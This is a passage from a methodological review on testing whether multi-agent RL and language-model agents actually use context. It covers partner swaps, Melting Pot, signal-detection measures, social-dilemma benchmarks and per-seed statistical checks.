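| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
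| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the last row, an evaluator who only removed the messages would conclude that their content added ten points, when a message about the wrong problem gave most of the same benefit. In the first row, the messages would seem to hardly matter, because two opposite effects nearly cancel. These estimates come from only 40 to 100 problems per model, and the interval around the +1.88 includes zero. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other language-model pairs, where input changes without any answer-specific content reproduced about three quarters of an oracle's gain over the receiver working alone.

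Two of Zhang and Emu's precautions also suit tests on observations. One is to replace a message with itself, which must produce no change if the software works correctly. The other is to set a margin for calling an effect negligible, because failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none. They set the margin at one percentage point and required the whole confidence interval to fall inside it, which none of the intervals they plotted did. An evaluator who wants to conclude that a policy ignores its observations needs a similar margin and enough episodes for the interval to fit within it.

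### Replacing partners in the Prediction Game

Swapping the partner can test whether an agent responds to its partner only if the agent can observe the partner's behaviour in time to react. In the lamp game, neither player sees the other's button, so no policy could adapt to a new partner. The constant team kept its full score only because the new partner happened to press the same button. With a partner who always presses right, it would score zero.

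In the Prediction Game, four agents earn reward by predicting one another's actions, and each can see its two neighbours' previous actions. Tessera and colleagues trained teams of four together, then replaced two members with scripted agents, without further training. The table shows average returns over ten seeds, with 95% confidence intervals for the scores after the swap.

| Agents | Original team | With two scripted partners | Change |
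|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 (4.41 to 5.20) | −52% |
| Sighted, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 (3.26 to 4.81) | −58% |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 (4.18 to 4.95) | −49% |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 (4.25 to 4.99) | −50% |

Tessera and colleagues describe the original sighted teams as near-optimal but do not give the maximum return, so the returns are best compared with each other. A maximum of 10 would be a doubtful assumption. The confidence interval for the sighted team with memory extends to 10.03, and the published reward formula, read literally, gives at most 4/3 per step, so a return of 10 would take seven and a half steps.

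The fall in returns alone does not show that the agents ignored their partners. Tessera and colleagues specify the scripted agents' actions but not their predictions. If those predictions count towards the reward and are often wrong, the return would fall however well the other two agents adapted.

The blind agents, which serve as the comparison, faced the same scripted partners under the same rules but had no way to adapt. The sighted agents could see what their neighbours had just done but had not learned to use this information. They scored no better than the blind agents, and the confidence intervals of all four groups overlap.

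When every partner keeps to a fixed pattern, an agent's observations hardly vary, so the mutual information between its observations and actions must be low even if the agent would respond to a change. The low mutual information in the original teams therefore could not show whether the agents would respond. Swapping in scripted partners changed what the agents observed, but the result does not show whether the sighted agents ignored the new observations or reacted to them in unhelpful ways. Comparing their action probabilities before and after the swap would show which happened.

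### Retraining with scripted partners

Tessera and colleagues also trained new agents alongside two scripted partners. Each scripted agent repeats an action for a fixed number of steps and then moves on to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. Its starting action varies at random between episodes, so the learning agents cannot agree on a fixed answer in advance.

Sighted agents with memory learned to predict these partners well. Sighted agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. One would expect this order from how the cycles work. In the example above, an agent can be right in about two steps out of three by predicting a repeat of the last action it saw. To predict the switches too, it must remember how long the current action has lasted. A blind agent cannot tell where the cycle began.

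The version with scripted partners therefore requires agents to use context, unlike the original game, which a constant policy can solve. The sighted agents' success also shows that such networks can learn from their observations, so an inability to do so does not explain the failed swap.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark based on swapping partners. Researchers train a population of agents on a game without seeing the test partners. The evaluator then places some of these agents in that game with "background" players, which Leibo and colleagues had trained to behave in particular ways. In a game about keeping a river clean, for example, one background player cleans only when others are cleaning. The first release had 21 games and more than 80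 test scenarios.

In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the background players and can often carry on with their own convention. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may need to work out how the others behave and fit in, so this mode is usually the stronger test of whether agents respond to their partners. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent, which reveals agents that can play only one role in a team.

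Several algorithms did well with their training partners but badly in the tests. In two of the games, versions that shared rewards between players scored about as well in training as versions that did not, but scored closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so partners who defected could exploit them. In a chemistry game, agents from one algorithm did well with varied teammates but poorly with copies of themselves, because some had learned specialised roles.

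A low test score can also mean that the new partners are harder to play with. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained extra agents, called exploiters, directly on each test scenario to estimate how much a policy could earn there. The estimate is rough, because some exploiters scored below the agents under test. The low end of their scale was an agent that acts at random, which a constant policy may beat easily, so a high score does not prove that an agent adapts. If the background players in a scenario always defect, the best response may also be constant, so the evaluator still needs a context-blind baseline for each scenario.

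Another limit is that policies tailored to the scoring rule can win even on unseen scenarios, as happened in a 2023 contest. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used four games and 51 scenarios that the entrants had not seen. A set of hand-written policies, one for each game, came first. They told teammates from strangers, avoided attacks and planned routes around obstacles, so they were not context-blind. But the scoring rule they were tailored to counted only the returns of the entrant's own agents.

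Many high-scoring entries left the background players with low returns. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same entry eliminated the only player from outside it and then divided the territory between them. The overall average also concealed that the top two entries did very well in some games and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that ranking entries on each game separately, and using several measures of social welfare, would have served the contest's aims better. Swapping partners makes it harder to succeed through a convention, but the result is still an average payoff, which can hide the behaviour that produced it.

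### Searching for starting states where a team fails

A fixed convention may work in most episodes but fail in a few that random testing can easily miss. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such cases by varying the starting state while keeping the observations and partners the same. Agents trained on a shared reward should expect similar future returns from the same situation, so the method runs an episode from a state only if their estimates differ by more than a set threshold. In most of the configurations tested, it found more failures than random testing or a genetic search.

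This search can find weak points, but it does not diagnose constant behaviour. Gross and colleagues define failure as an unusually low return, and they acknowledge that this definition cannot separate poor coordination from one agent's own mistakes. The method is also unsuited to blind agents, because a blind agent's estimate at the start of an episode is the same whatever the state. The gap between two such agents' estimates therefore never changes and cannot identify the states where they fail.

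### Whether a partner swap is fair

A team trained with fixed partners has good reason to rely on a convention. Whether it is fair to penalise the team for failing with strangers depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If a company trains four warehouse robots together and will always use them together, their return as a team is the right measure, and swapping partners tests an ability they will never need. Leibo and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a maker of self-driving cars cannot know how many of the other vehicles on the road will be its own.

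Many benchmarks fall between these cases. They train and test agents together, but researchers interpret high scores as evidence that the agents can infer what their partners will do. Swapping partners is a fair test of that interpretation, even if it is not a fair way to rank the teams.

A swap is also fair only if a good score is possible with the new partners, which the evaluator can check by training agents with them. In the Prediction Game, the retrained agents with memory succeeded, which shows that agents can learn to predict scripted partners of this kind.

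Even then, a failed swap does not show that a team ignores its observations. Suppose one lamp-game team presses left on red and right on green, while another team does the reverse. Both teams respond to the lamp at every step, but a pair with one player from each would never match because their conventions are incompatible. To see that both players use the lamp, an evaluator has to change its colour and check whether their actions change.

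## Testing whether an agent tells partners apart

Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates and an agent that plays tit for tat each earn 30 against cooperative partners. If 5% of the partners always defect, always cooperating averages 28.50 and tit for tat averages 28.95. If half of them always defect, the averages are 15.0 and 19.5. Average payoff can therefore distinguish the two policies only if the test includes partners that require different responses.

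When defectors are rare, telling the two policies apart takes many episodes. If 5% of randomly drawn partners are defectors, an evaluator needs about 1,260 episodes per policy before the expected gap is twice its standard error, compared with 66 if half are defectors. Recording the agent's moves is faster, because in a single episode against a partner who always defects, tit for tat cooperates once and the other policy cooperates ten times.

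Whether an agent gains from telling partners apart also depends on how the cooperative partners play. If they cooperate unconditionally, the agent earns most by defecting against everyone. If they play tit for tat, it should cooperate with them and defect against the rest. When half the partners play tit for tat and half always defect, the best fixed schedule of moves averages 16.5, tit for tat averages 19.5 and the best responsive policy averages 20.5, so the value of context is 4.0.

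### Discriminability and d-prime

Discriminability is how often an agent cooperates with good partners, meaning those with whom cooperating raises its payoff, minus how often it cooperates with bad ones. An agent that cooperates 95% of the time with good partners and 30% of the time with bad ones has a discriminability of 0.65. Over ten rounds, tit for tat scores 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, because it cooperates with a defector in the first round, before it has seen the defector move.

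Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, offers a second measure. Suppose the agent forms a noisy impression of each partner and cooperates when that impression exceeds a cutoff. Impressions of good and bad partners follow normal distributions with the same spread but different means. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

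*d′* = *z*(cooperation rate with good partners) − *z*(cooperation rate with bad partners)

The function *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. In the example, *z*(0.95) is 1.645 and *z*(0.30) is −0.524, so *d′* is about 2.17.

If the assumptions hold, *d′* estimates how well an agent can tell partners apart, regardless of how readily it cooperates in general. An agent with equally accurate impressions but a lower cutoff might cooperate with good partners 99% of the time and with bad ones 56% of the time. Its *d′* is still about 2.17, but its discriminability, which is the difference between those two cooperation rates, drops to 0.43.

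The formula fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because *z* is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of cooperative moves and 1 to the number of decisions before calculating each rate. With this correction, an agent that cooperates in all 20 decisions with good partners and in none of 20 with bad ones gets a *d′* of 3.96. With 200 decisions of each kind, the same perfect record gives 5.62, so evaluators should compare only agents with equal numbers of decisions.

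The test also needs equal numbers of decisions with good and bad partners. If an agent cooperates in all 100 decisions with good partners and all 10 with bad ones, its corrected cooperation rates are 0.995 and 0.955. These rates give a *d′* of 0.89, even though the agent treats all partners alike.

With equal numbers, always cooperating and always defecting each score zero on both measures. A zero shows that an agent does not tell partners apart, but it does not show whether others can exploit the agent, so the evaluator should also report the two cooperation rates.

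### The measures in SODE

SODE, a benchmark for language-model agents that Jung and colleagues released in May 2026, includes several measures of this kind. In its main test, an agent plays 50 episodes of 30 rounds against each of four scripted opponents. All four opponents use zero-determinant strategies, which hold the two players' long-run payoffs to a fixed linear relationship. Two are extortionate and two are generous. The table gives each opponent's probability of cooperating, which depends only on the previous round.

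| Opponent | First round | After both cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After only the opponent cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0 | 0.692 | 0.538 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild extortion | 0 | 0.857 | 0.786 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild generosity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.364 |

The regime measure is the agent's cooperation rate with the generous opponents minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The post-exploitation measure is the agent's cooperation rate right after both players cooperated minus its rate right after the agent cooperated and the opponent defected. Tit for tat scores 1 on this measure and always cooperate scores 0. Always defect has no score because it never cooperates, so neither rate can be calculated.

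| Model | Type | Regime | Post-exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | Reasoning | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reminder | Instruction-tuned | −0.10 | −0.18 |

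Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models often show "passive compliance", a reluctance to retaliate that leaves them open to exploitation. Llama fits this description well, since it cooperated more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones, and more after an opponent had exploited it. Gemma fits it less well because it cooperated somewhat less after exploitation. Olmo, a reasoning model, scored lower than Gemma on both measures, so the contrast between instruction-tuned and reasoning models comes mostly from Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

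The smallest regime scores may also be noise. With 100 episodes per regime, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 0.07, and the scores of both Olmo and Gemma fall within that range.

The reminder was a sentence telling the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. It raised Qwen's regime score from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous opponents. Qwen's recorded reasoning may explain why this helped. Without the reminder, Qwen often treated the opponent's chance of cooperating as fixed and compared the payoffs for one round, in which defection always gives the higher payoff. A low score can therefore reflect how a model approaches the task rather than an inability to tell partners apart.

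Llama's scores barely changed, with a baseline of −0.12 and a regime score of −0.10. Jung and colleagues compare that regime score with a baseline of −0.03, which is the average for Llama and Gemma.

For the reputation measure, the agent plays a single round with a stranger after seeing the stranger's recent moves and a public score from −5 to +5. The measure is the agent's cooperation rate with strangers who score +3 or more minus its rate with those who score −3 or less. Reasoning models averaged 0.53 and instruction-tuned models 0.37. Although the instruction-tuned models' average regime score was about zero, they did tell partners apart when the prompt stated each partner's record, which is easier than working out from play what kind of partner they have.

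### Why discriminating does not pay against SODE's opponents

An agent can maximize its payoff without distinguishing between SODE's four opponents. The next table gives the expected payoff per round over 30 rounds, calculated from the opponents' published probabilities.

| Policy | Strong extortion | Mild extortion | Mild generosity | Strong generosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.83 | 2.45 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
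| Tit for tat | 1.08 | 1.32 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.10 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 2.31 | 1.50 |

Against the two extortioners, always cooperating earns more than tit for tat, even though the strong extortioner earns about twice as much as the agent that always cooperates. They cooperate fairly often after the agent cooperates and never after it defects, so with each defection the agent loses more in later rounds than it gains immediately. Tit for tat soon ends up in mutual defection with them.

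Cooperating for 29 rounds and defecting in the last is the best policy against all four opponents, so the value of context is zero. Jung and colleagues' payoff plots fit this analysis. The reasoning models discriminated more between opponents on average, but they ended up close to mutual defection with the extortioners and earned little.

The reputation test has the same property. It lasts one round, and defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the stranger's score.

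SODE's measures can still be useful, because their purpose is to compare models with people. Jung and colleagues cite experiments in which people retaliated against extortion and cooperated more with partners who had good reputations. Retaliation can also raise a player's payoff if the extortioner learns from it or if other players are watching, but neither condition holds in a private game against a scripted opponent. To test whether an agent tells partners apart when it should, an evaluator needs partners with different best responses, such as tit for tat and always defect.

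### Reciprocity, persistence and matching

An agent's moves can depend on its partner's moves or on its own habits, and a poorly chosen measure doesn't distinguish the two. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated them in 10,000 ten-round games. Each of five commercial models played against a copy of itself, in five languages and at ten payoff scales. Each player's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish.

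Let *p*CD be the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, with the agent's own move written first. Three contrasts then describe how the agent responds to the previous round:

- Reciprocity = ½ [(*p*CC − *p*CD) + (*p*DC − *p*DD)], the effect of the partner's last move
- Persistence = ½ [(*p*CC − *p*DC) + (*p*CD − *p*DD)], the effect of the agent's own last move
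- Matching = ½ [(*p*CC − *p*CD) − (*p*DC − *p*DD)], the effect of whether the two moves were the same

Tit for tat has a reciprocity of 1 and scores 0 on the other two measures. An agent that always repeats its own last move has a persistence of 1. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that earned a high payoff and otherwise switches, has a matching score of 1.

Researchers often measure reciprocity by *p*CD − *p*DC instead. They expect a negative value because a reciprocal agent should cooperate less after its partner has exploited it than after it has exploited its partner. But the agent's own last move also differs between the two situations. The difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, so an agent whose persistence exceeds its reciprocity gets a positive value even if it reciprocates.

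| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | *p*CD − *p*DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 | 0.84 |

Judged by the last column, all five models would seem to reward defection and punish cooperation. Only Qwen does so.

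SODE's post-exploitation measure avoids this error because it compares two situations in which the agent made the same move. It equals *p*CC − *p*CD, which is reciprocity plus matching. For the same reason, it can't tell tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift apart, since both score 1.

Persistence can be high even when no agent uses its own history. Suppose half the agents in a sample always cooperate and half always defect. Every agent then repeats its previous action, so persistence is 1 even though every policy is constant.

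The study's estimates could have this problem because they pool agents with cooperative and selfish prompts. For Qwen, the prompt alone changed the cooperation rate by 57 to 92 percentage points, depending on the payoff scale. Much of its persistence of 0.75 may therefore come from pooling two groups of nearly constant agents. Calculating the contrasts separately for each prompt would reduce the problem, and comparing agents within each group would show how much remains.

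### When it makes sense to stop checking a partner

A weak response to a defection can also be sensible if checking what a partner did reduces the agent's payoff. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models a strategy that starts with tit for tat and checks its partner every round. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, it cooperates and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat for the rest of the game.

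In one version, mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 1 per round, each check subtracts 0.25, and the trusting strategy checks every round for three rounds and then a quarter of the time. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, checks reduce tit for tat's total payoff by 12.5 and the trusting strategy's by about 3.7 on average. In simulated populations whose members copy more successful strategies, the trusting strategy was common in the prisoner's dilemma, while unconditional cooperation almost disappeared.

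Both strategies may fail to respond to a late defection, but an evaluator can tell them apart with partners who always defect. The trusting strategy is still checking every round at the start of the game, so it retaliates immediately. The evaluator can also measure how long the agent takes to notice a betrayal by adding a partner who cooperates for several rounds and then defects for the rest of the game. The trusting strategy takes four rounds on average, so a test that covers only the next move would usually miss its response.

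### Responding to context that should not matter

An agent can also fail by responding to differences irrelevant to its choice. Han and colleagues tested this by multiplying every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Like a change of currency, this leaves the best move unchanged in every situation, so an agent that chooses moves only by their payoffs should play exactly as before.

All five models cooperated at different rates across the ten scales. Grok's rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT's from 44% to 68%, Gemini's from 68% to 87%, Qwen's from 40% to 49% and Claude's from 37% to 45%. When Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among games, ranges this wide were very rare for every model. The history of play cannot fully explain the effect, because Grok's first-round cooperation alone varied by 76 percentage points.

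The payoff scale also changed how the models responded to their prompts. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if it called them cooperative.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction of no change has a limit. The prompts describe a criminal interrogation and give each player a character, and both stay the same when the payoffs change. A model that gives weight to the story as well as the numbers could, without being inconsistent, behave differently when the numbers grow. The format of the numbers explains little of the change, at least for Gemini. Writing the same payoffs with an extra decimal place changed its cooperation by about one percentage point, while a tenfold increase in the payoffs changed it by about ten points.

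General measures of context dependence, such as mutual information, count any response to context, including responses to changes that should not affect behavior. An evaluator should therefore measure two differences. Discriminability should be large when partners call for different treatment, and the change in cooperation between versions of the game that call for the same treatment should be close to zero. Both measures are needed because a constant policy passes the second test perfectly but fails the first, and an agent that reacts to everything may pass only the first.

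Averaging over models can hide this kind of sensitivity. The five models' average cooperation rate varied by only 15 percentage points across the scales, less than the rates of GPT, Gemini and Grok each varied, because some models became more cooperative where others became less so.

### How cooperative models fare when the population adapts

A policy's payoff also depends on which other policies remain in the population. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models against one another in four social dilemmas. It first calculated each model's average payoff in a population with equal shares of all six. It then adjusted the shares over 1,000 steps, increasing those of models with higher payoffs at the expense of the others, and calculated each model's payoff against the final population.

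The table shows results for single games and for repeated play with the same partners. Everyone earns a payoff of 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate.

| | All models, equal shares | All models, after adaptation | GPT-4o, equal shares | GPT-4o, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single games | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| Repeated games | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

In single games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas, while the other models nearly always defected. They earned more at its expense, and adaptation pushed it out of the population. Average payoffs then fell because few cooperators remained to exploit. In repeated games, where agents can respond to what their partners did earlier, adaptation instead led to almost full cooperation.

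Rankings can also change. In one public goods game where players could agree on payments to each other, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the equal population and the second-lowest after adaptation.

For example, in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always defect earns the highest average payoff, as before, when always defect, always cooperate and tit for tat are equally common. If each policy's share grows in proportion to its payoff, always defect spreads at first, mostly at the expense of always cooperate. After two steps, so few agents always cooperate that tit for tat earns more than always defect. The final population is about 86% tit for tat and 14% always cooperate, with no defectors.

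Adaptation therefore removes the policy that had the highest average at the start, but it does not distinguish between the two that remain. Without defectors, tit for tat and always cooperate both earn 30 again. To tell which one an agent resembles, an evaluator must reintroduce partners who defect.

Tewolde and colleagues also looked at how models respond to a partner's record when partners change every round. The models distinguished bad partners from good ones, defecting in 80% to 100% of cases against partners who had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record.

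### Matching human averages without matching individual behaviour

Average cooperation rates have the same weakness as average payoffs. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, using language models instead of people. They tried nine models and chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation came closest to the human average, so the close match is partly a result of selection.

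The experiment used two networks, a regular grid and an irregular network in which some players had many more neighbours than others. In half the conditions, the neighbours changed at random every round. The table compares the average cooperation rate and its standard deviation across individuals.

| Condition | Human average | Model average | Human spread | Model spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
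| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The model also reproduced the early fall in human cooperation and its later levelling off. But in three of the four conditions, the model's agents were much more alike than the people were.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the grid with fixed neighbours, after an agent had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed by about 40 percentage points from a person's in the same situation. After an agent had defected, having more cooperative neighbours changed its chance of cooperating in the opposite direction to the human trend.

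Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared these results with a simulated population whose members all followed the same constant policy, ignoring their neighbours and cooperating at random at the average human rate. They measured the distance between two populations as the average amount by which individual cooperation rates would have to shift for one distribution to match the other. The constant population was closer to the human distribution than the language model was on the irregular network with fixed neighbours (0.074 against 0.091) and on the grid with changing neighbours (0.125 against 0.136). The language model was closer on the irregular network with changing neighbours (0.109 against 0.126).

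## Comparing algorithms when some of them may ignore context

The result of comparing algorithms depends on how much each context counts towards the score and on whether the evaluator looks at every trained policy or only at their average. The earlier 90/10 task shows how much these choices matter. Both agents must choose the action that fits the context, and each again reads the context correctly 85% of the time.

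### Three algorithms on the 90/10 task

Suppose an evaluator trains three algorithms with ten random seeds each. The constant algorithm always produces a pair that plays action 1. The reading algorithm always produces a pair that follows its readings. The mixed algorithm produces a constant pair in six seeds and a reading pair in four.

| Algorithm | Average return | Return with both contexts weighted equally | Return in the worst context | Context dependence |
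|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Mixed | 0.829 | 0.589 | 0.289 | 0.06 bits |
| Reading | 0.7225 | 0.7225 | 0.7225 | 0.15 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between the context and one agent's action, averaged over seeds. The constant algorithm has the highest average return and comes last in every other column. The mixed algorithm is always second because its results are an average of the other two algorithms' results.

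Context dependence also changes with the mix of contexts. The reading pair's 0.15 bits would rise to 0.39 with the same policy if the two contexts were equally common. An evaluator should therefore measure every algorithm on the same mix.

### Choosing the weights

If the claim is about expected payoff in use, each context's weight should match how often it will occur in use. If the claim is about ability, equal weights are usually better, because success in a common context then cannot hide failure in a rare one. The worst-context return suits the stricter claim that the policy copes with every context tested. The context frequencies in a benchmark often suit none of these claims, since its designers may have chosen them for convenience.

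Scores under equal weighting depend on how the evaluator divides up the contexts. Suppose context 1 comes in three versions that all call for action 1. With four contexts weighted equally, the constant pair earns 0.75, more than the reading pair. The evaluator can avoid this by grouping contexts that call for the same action, and should fix the groups before seeing any results.

Noise biases the measured worst-context return downward. If the reading pair faced 20 contexts for 20 steps each, the lowest of its 20 measured returns would average about 0.53, although its true return in each context is 0.7225. Using some of the data to find the worst context and the rest to estimate the return there removes this bias. If the evaluator can set the context, it also helps to test each one equally often and apply the weights afterwards. Otherwise, only 100 of every 1,000 steps occur in context 2.

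*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) tested eleven algorithms on cooperative tasks with no opponents. Three methods designed to improve exploration, which had done very well on StarCraft or simulated football, performed worse than standard methods on most of these tasks. An overall ranking therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark includes.

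### Looking at each seed

Six of the mixed algorithm's ten seeds earn 0.90 and four earn 0.7225, so none earns the average return of 0.829. The standard deviation of 0.09 does not show this split, because ten evenly spread returns could have the same mean and standard deviation.

With few seeds, an evaluator may see only one kind of policy. If each run of the mixed algorithm has a 60% chance of becoming constant, three runs will all produce the same kind 28% of the time. The chance falls to 9% with five runs and to less than 1% with ten.

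More test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) argues that comparisons of training objectives should count training runs, because test examples from the same run are not independent evidence about the objective. Suppose the evaluator tests each of the ten mixed pairs for 1,000 steps. Treating all 10,000 steps as independent gives the average a standard error of about 0.004, but calculating it from the ten seeds gives 0.029, more than seven times as much.

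Researchers often use the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs, to limit the influence of unusual runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that comparing averages of five runs per task on one Atari benchmark produced false positives more than half the time, which is the kind of problem this measure addresses. But if eight of ten seeds became constant and two learned to read the context, the interquartile mean would be exactly 0.90, and the two pairs that read the context would not affect it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends confidence intervals based on resampling runs within each task, and warns that they are too narrow with only three runs. These intervals show how uncertain an average is, but not whether it combines two kinds of policy.

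*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to develop new learning algorithms, publishes the return of every seed. On the single-agent task MountainCar, one of its algorithms averaged −144.9 over ten seeds. Two seeds scored −200, the score for failure, and the other eight averaged about −131. *RLDISCOVER* originally used three seeds for this task but switched to ten because the outcomes were so divided.

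Published averages sometimes suggest a similar split. In the cooking game Overcooked, Papadopoulos and colleagues report 86.67 ± 122.57 for one algorithm and 300 ± 300 for another. If the ± values are standard deviations, returns of 0, 0 and 260 would produce the first result exactly, and returns of 0 and 600 would produce the second. This is only a guess, since the paper describes five seeds and 75% confidence intervals, but the individual returns would confirm or refute it.

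Matching returns from different algorithms are another warning sign. For the five trust games in the Coopetition-Gym benchmark, Pant and Yu list the same average return, 41,160, and the same standard deviation, 22,002, for LOLA and independent REINFORCE, which are quite different algorithms. One row may be a copying error, or both algorithms may have settled on the same fixed outputs, which would produce identical returns because the payoffs in these games follow deterministically from the actions. A quick check would be to compare each run's return with those of the benchmark's 101 constant policies.

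The policy pair a user gets from an algorithm depends on how they choose among its runs. Someone who trains the mixed algorithm three times and keeps the run with the highest average return will get a constant pair 94% of the time. Keeping the run with the highest equally weighted return instead gives a reading pair 78% of the time. Researchers who report each algorithm's best run on a benchmark should therefore state how they chose it.

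### Testing for two clusters of returns

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a sample has more than one peak. Its statistic, the dip, is the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The threshold for a large dip depends on the sample size, so dips from studies with different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable. *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a standardised version with one threshold for all sample sizes.

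Pant and Yu chose to describe an algorithm as converging to two different outcomes only if this test supported the claim. They applied this rule to a game about a platform and its developers, where the average returns of four algorithms fell by 59% to 93% when they added seeds. The individual returns appeared to form two clusters, one at roughly 2,500 to 3,400 and the other at roughly 42,000 to 117,000. Pant and Yu report results for three of the four algorithms, with 16 runs each.

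| Algorithm | Dip | *p*-value | Two clusters supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 0.142 | 0.0036 | Yes |
| MADDPG | 0.139 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| M3DDPG | 0.088 | 0.349 | No |

Pant and Yu also applied the rule in another experiment, where 30 runs of ISAC looked as if they might fall into two groups. The test gave *p* = 0.88, so they withdrew that explanation.

Describing M3DDPG's returns as having a single peak goes too far, because the dip test only failed to show otherwise. For two tight, well-separated clusters, the dip is about half the share of runs in the smaller one. Three runs out of 16 would give a dip of about 0.09, close to M3DDPG's value, so its returns may have included a small second cluster. Similarly, the test would probably detect the mixed algorithm's split of six and four runs, but not a split of eight and two.

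The positive results also need cautious interpretation, because Pant and Yu pooled runs trained with different rewards to get 16 runs per algorithm. Two clusters could therefore appear because the rewards led to different returns, even if all runs with the same reward reached similar returns. Testing each reward separately would rule this out but would need more seeds.

Finding two genuine clusters does not show that either one contains constant policies. In the 90/10 task, the constant pairs form the higher cluster, but in the donation game described at the start, the runs that ignored reputation earned less than the others. A low cluster may also come from failed training or from a poor convention that still responds to context. On MountainCar, a policy that always pushes right scores −200 because the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, but a policy that pushes at random gets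 the same score.

The reverse can also happen. In the lamp game, constant and responsive teams all get full marks, so they would form a single cluster. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that policies with identical returns may behave differently in the same states. The evaluator should therefore run every seed's policy on the same set of recorded situations and measure how much each policy's output depends on context.

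### Testing whether tuning is to blame

An algorithm may produce constant policies because the evaluator chose poor training settings. Pant and Yu tested this possibility in an extended version of a game based on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony. Each firm chooses how much to invest and how much of the shared value to take for itself. With most versions of the payoffs, IPPO learned to take nothing, while ISAC learned to take some.

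The entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards an agent for varying its actions, was an obvious possible cause of the collapse. Pant and Yu trained IPPO on one version of the payoffs where it tended to collapse, using coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 (the default), 0.05 and 0.20. At every setting, the agents still took nothing in most seeds.

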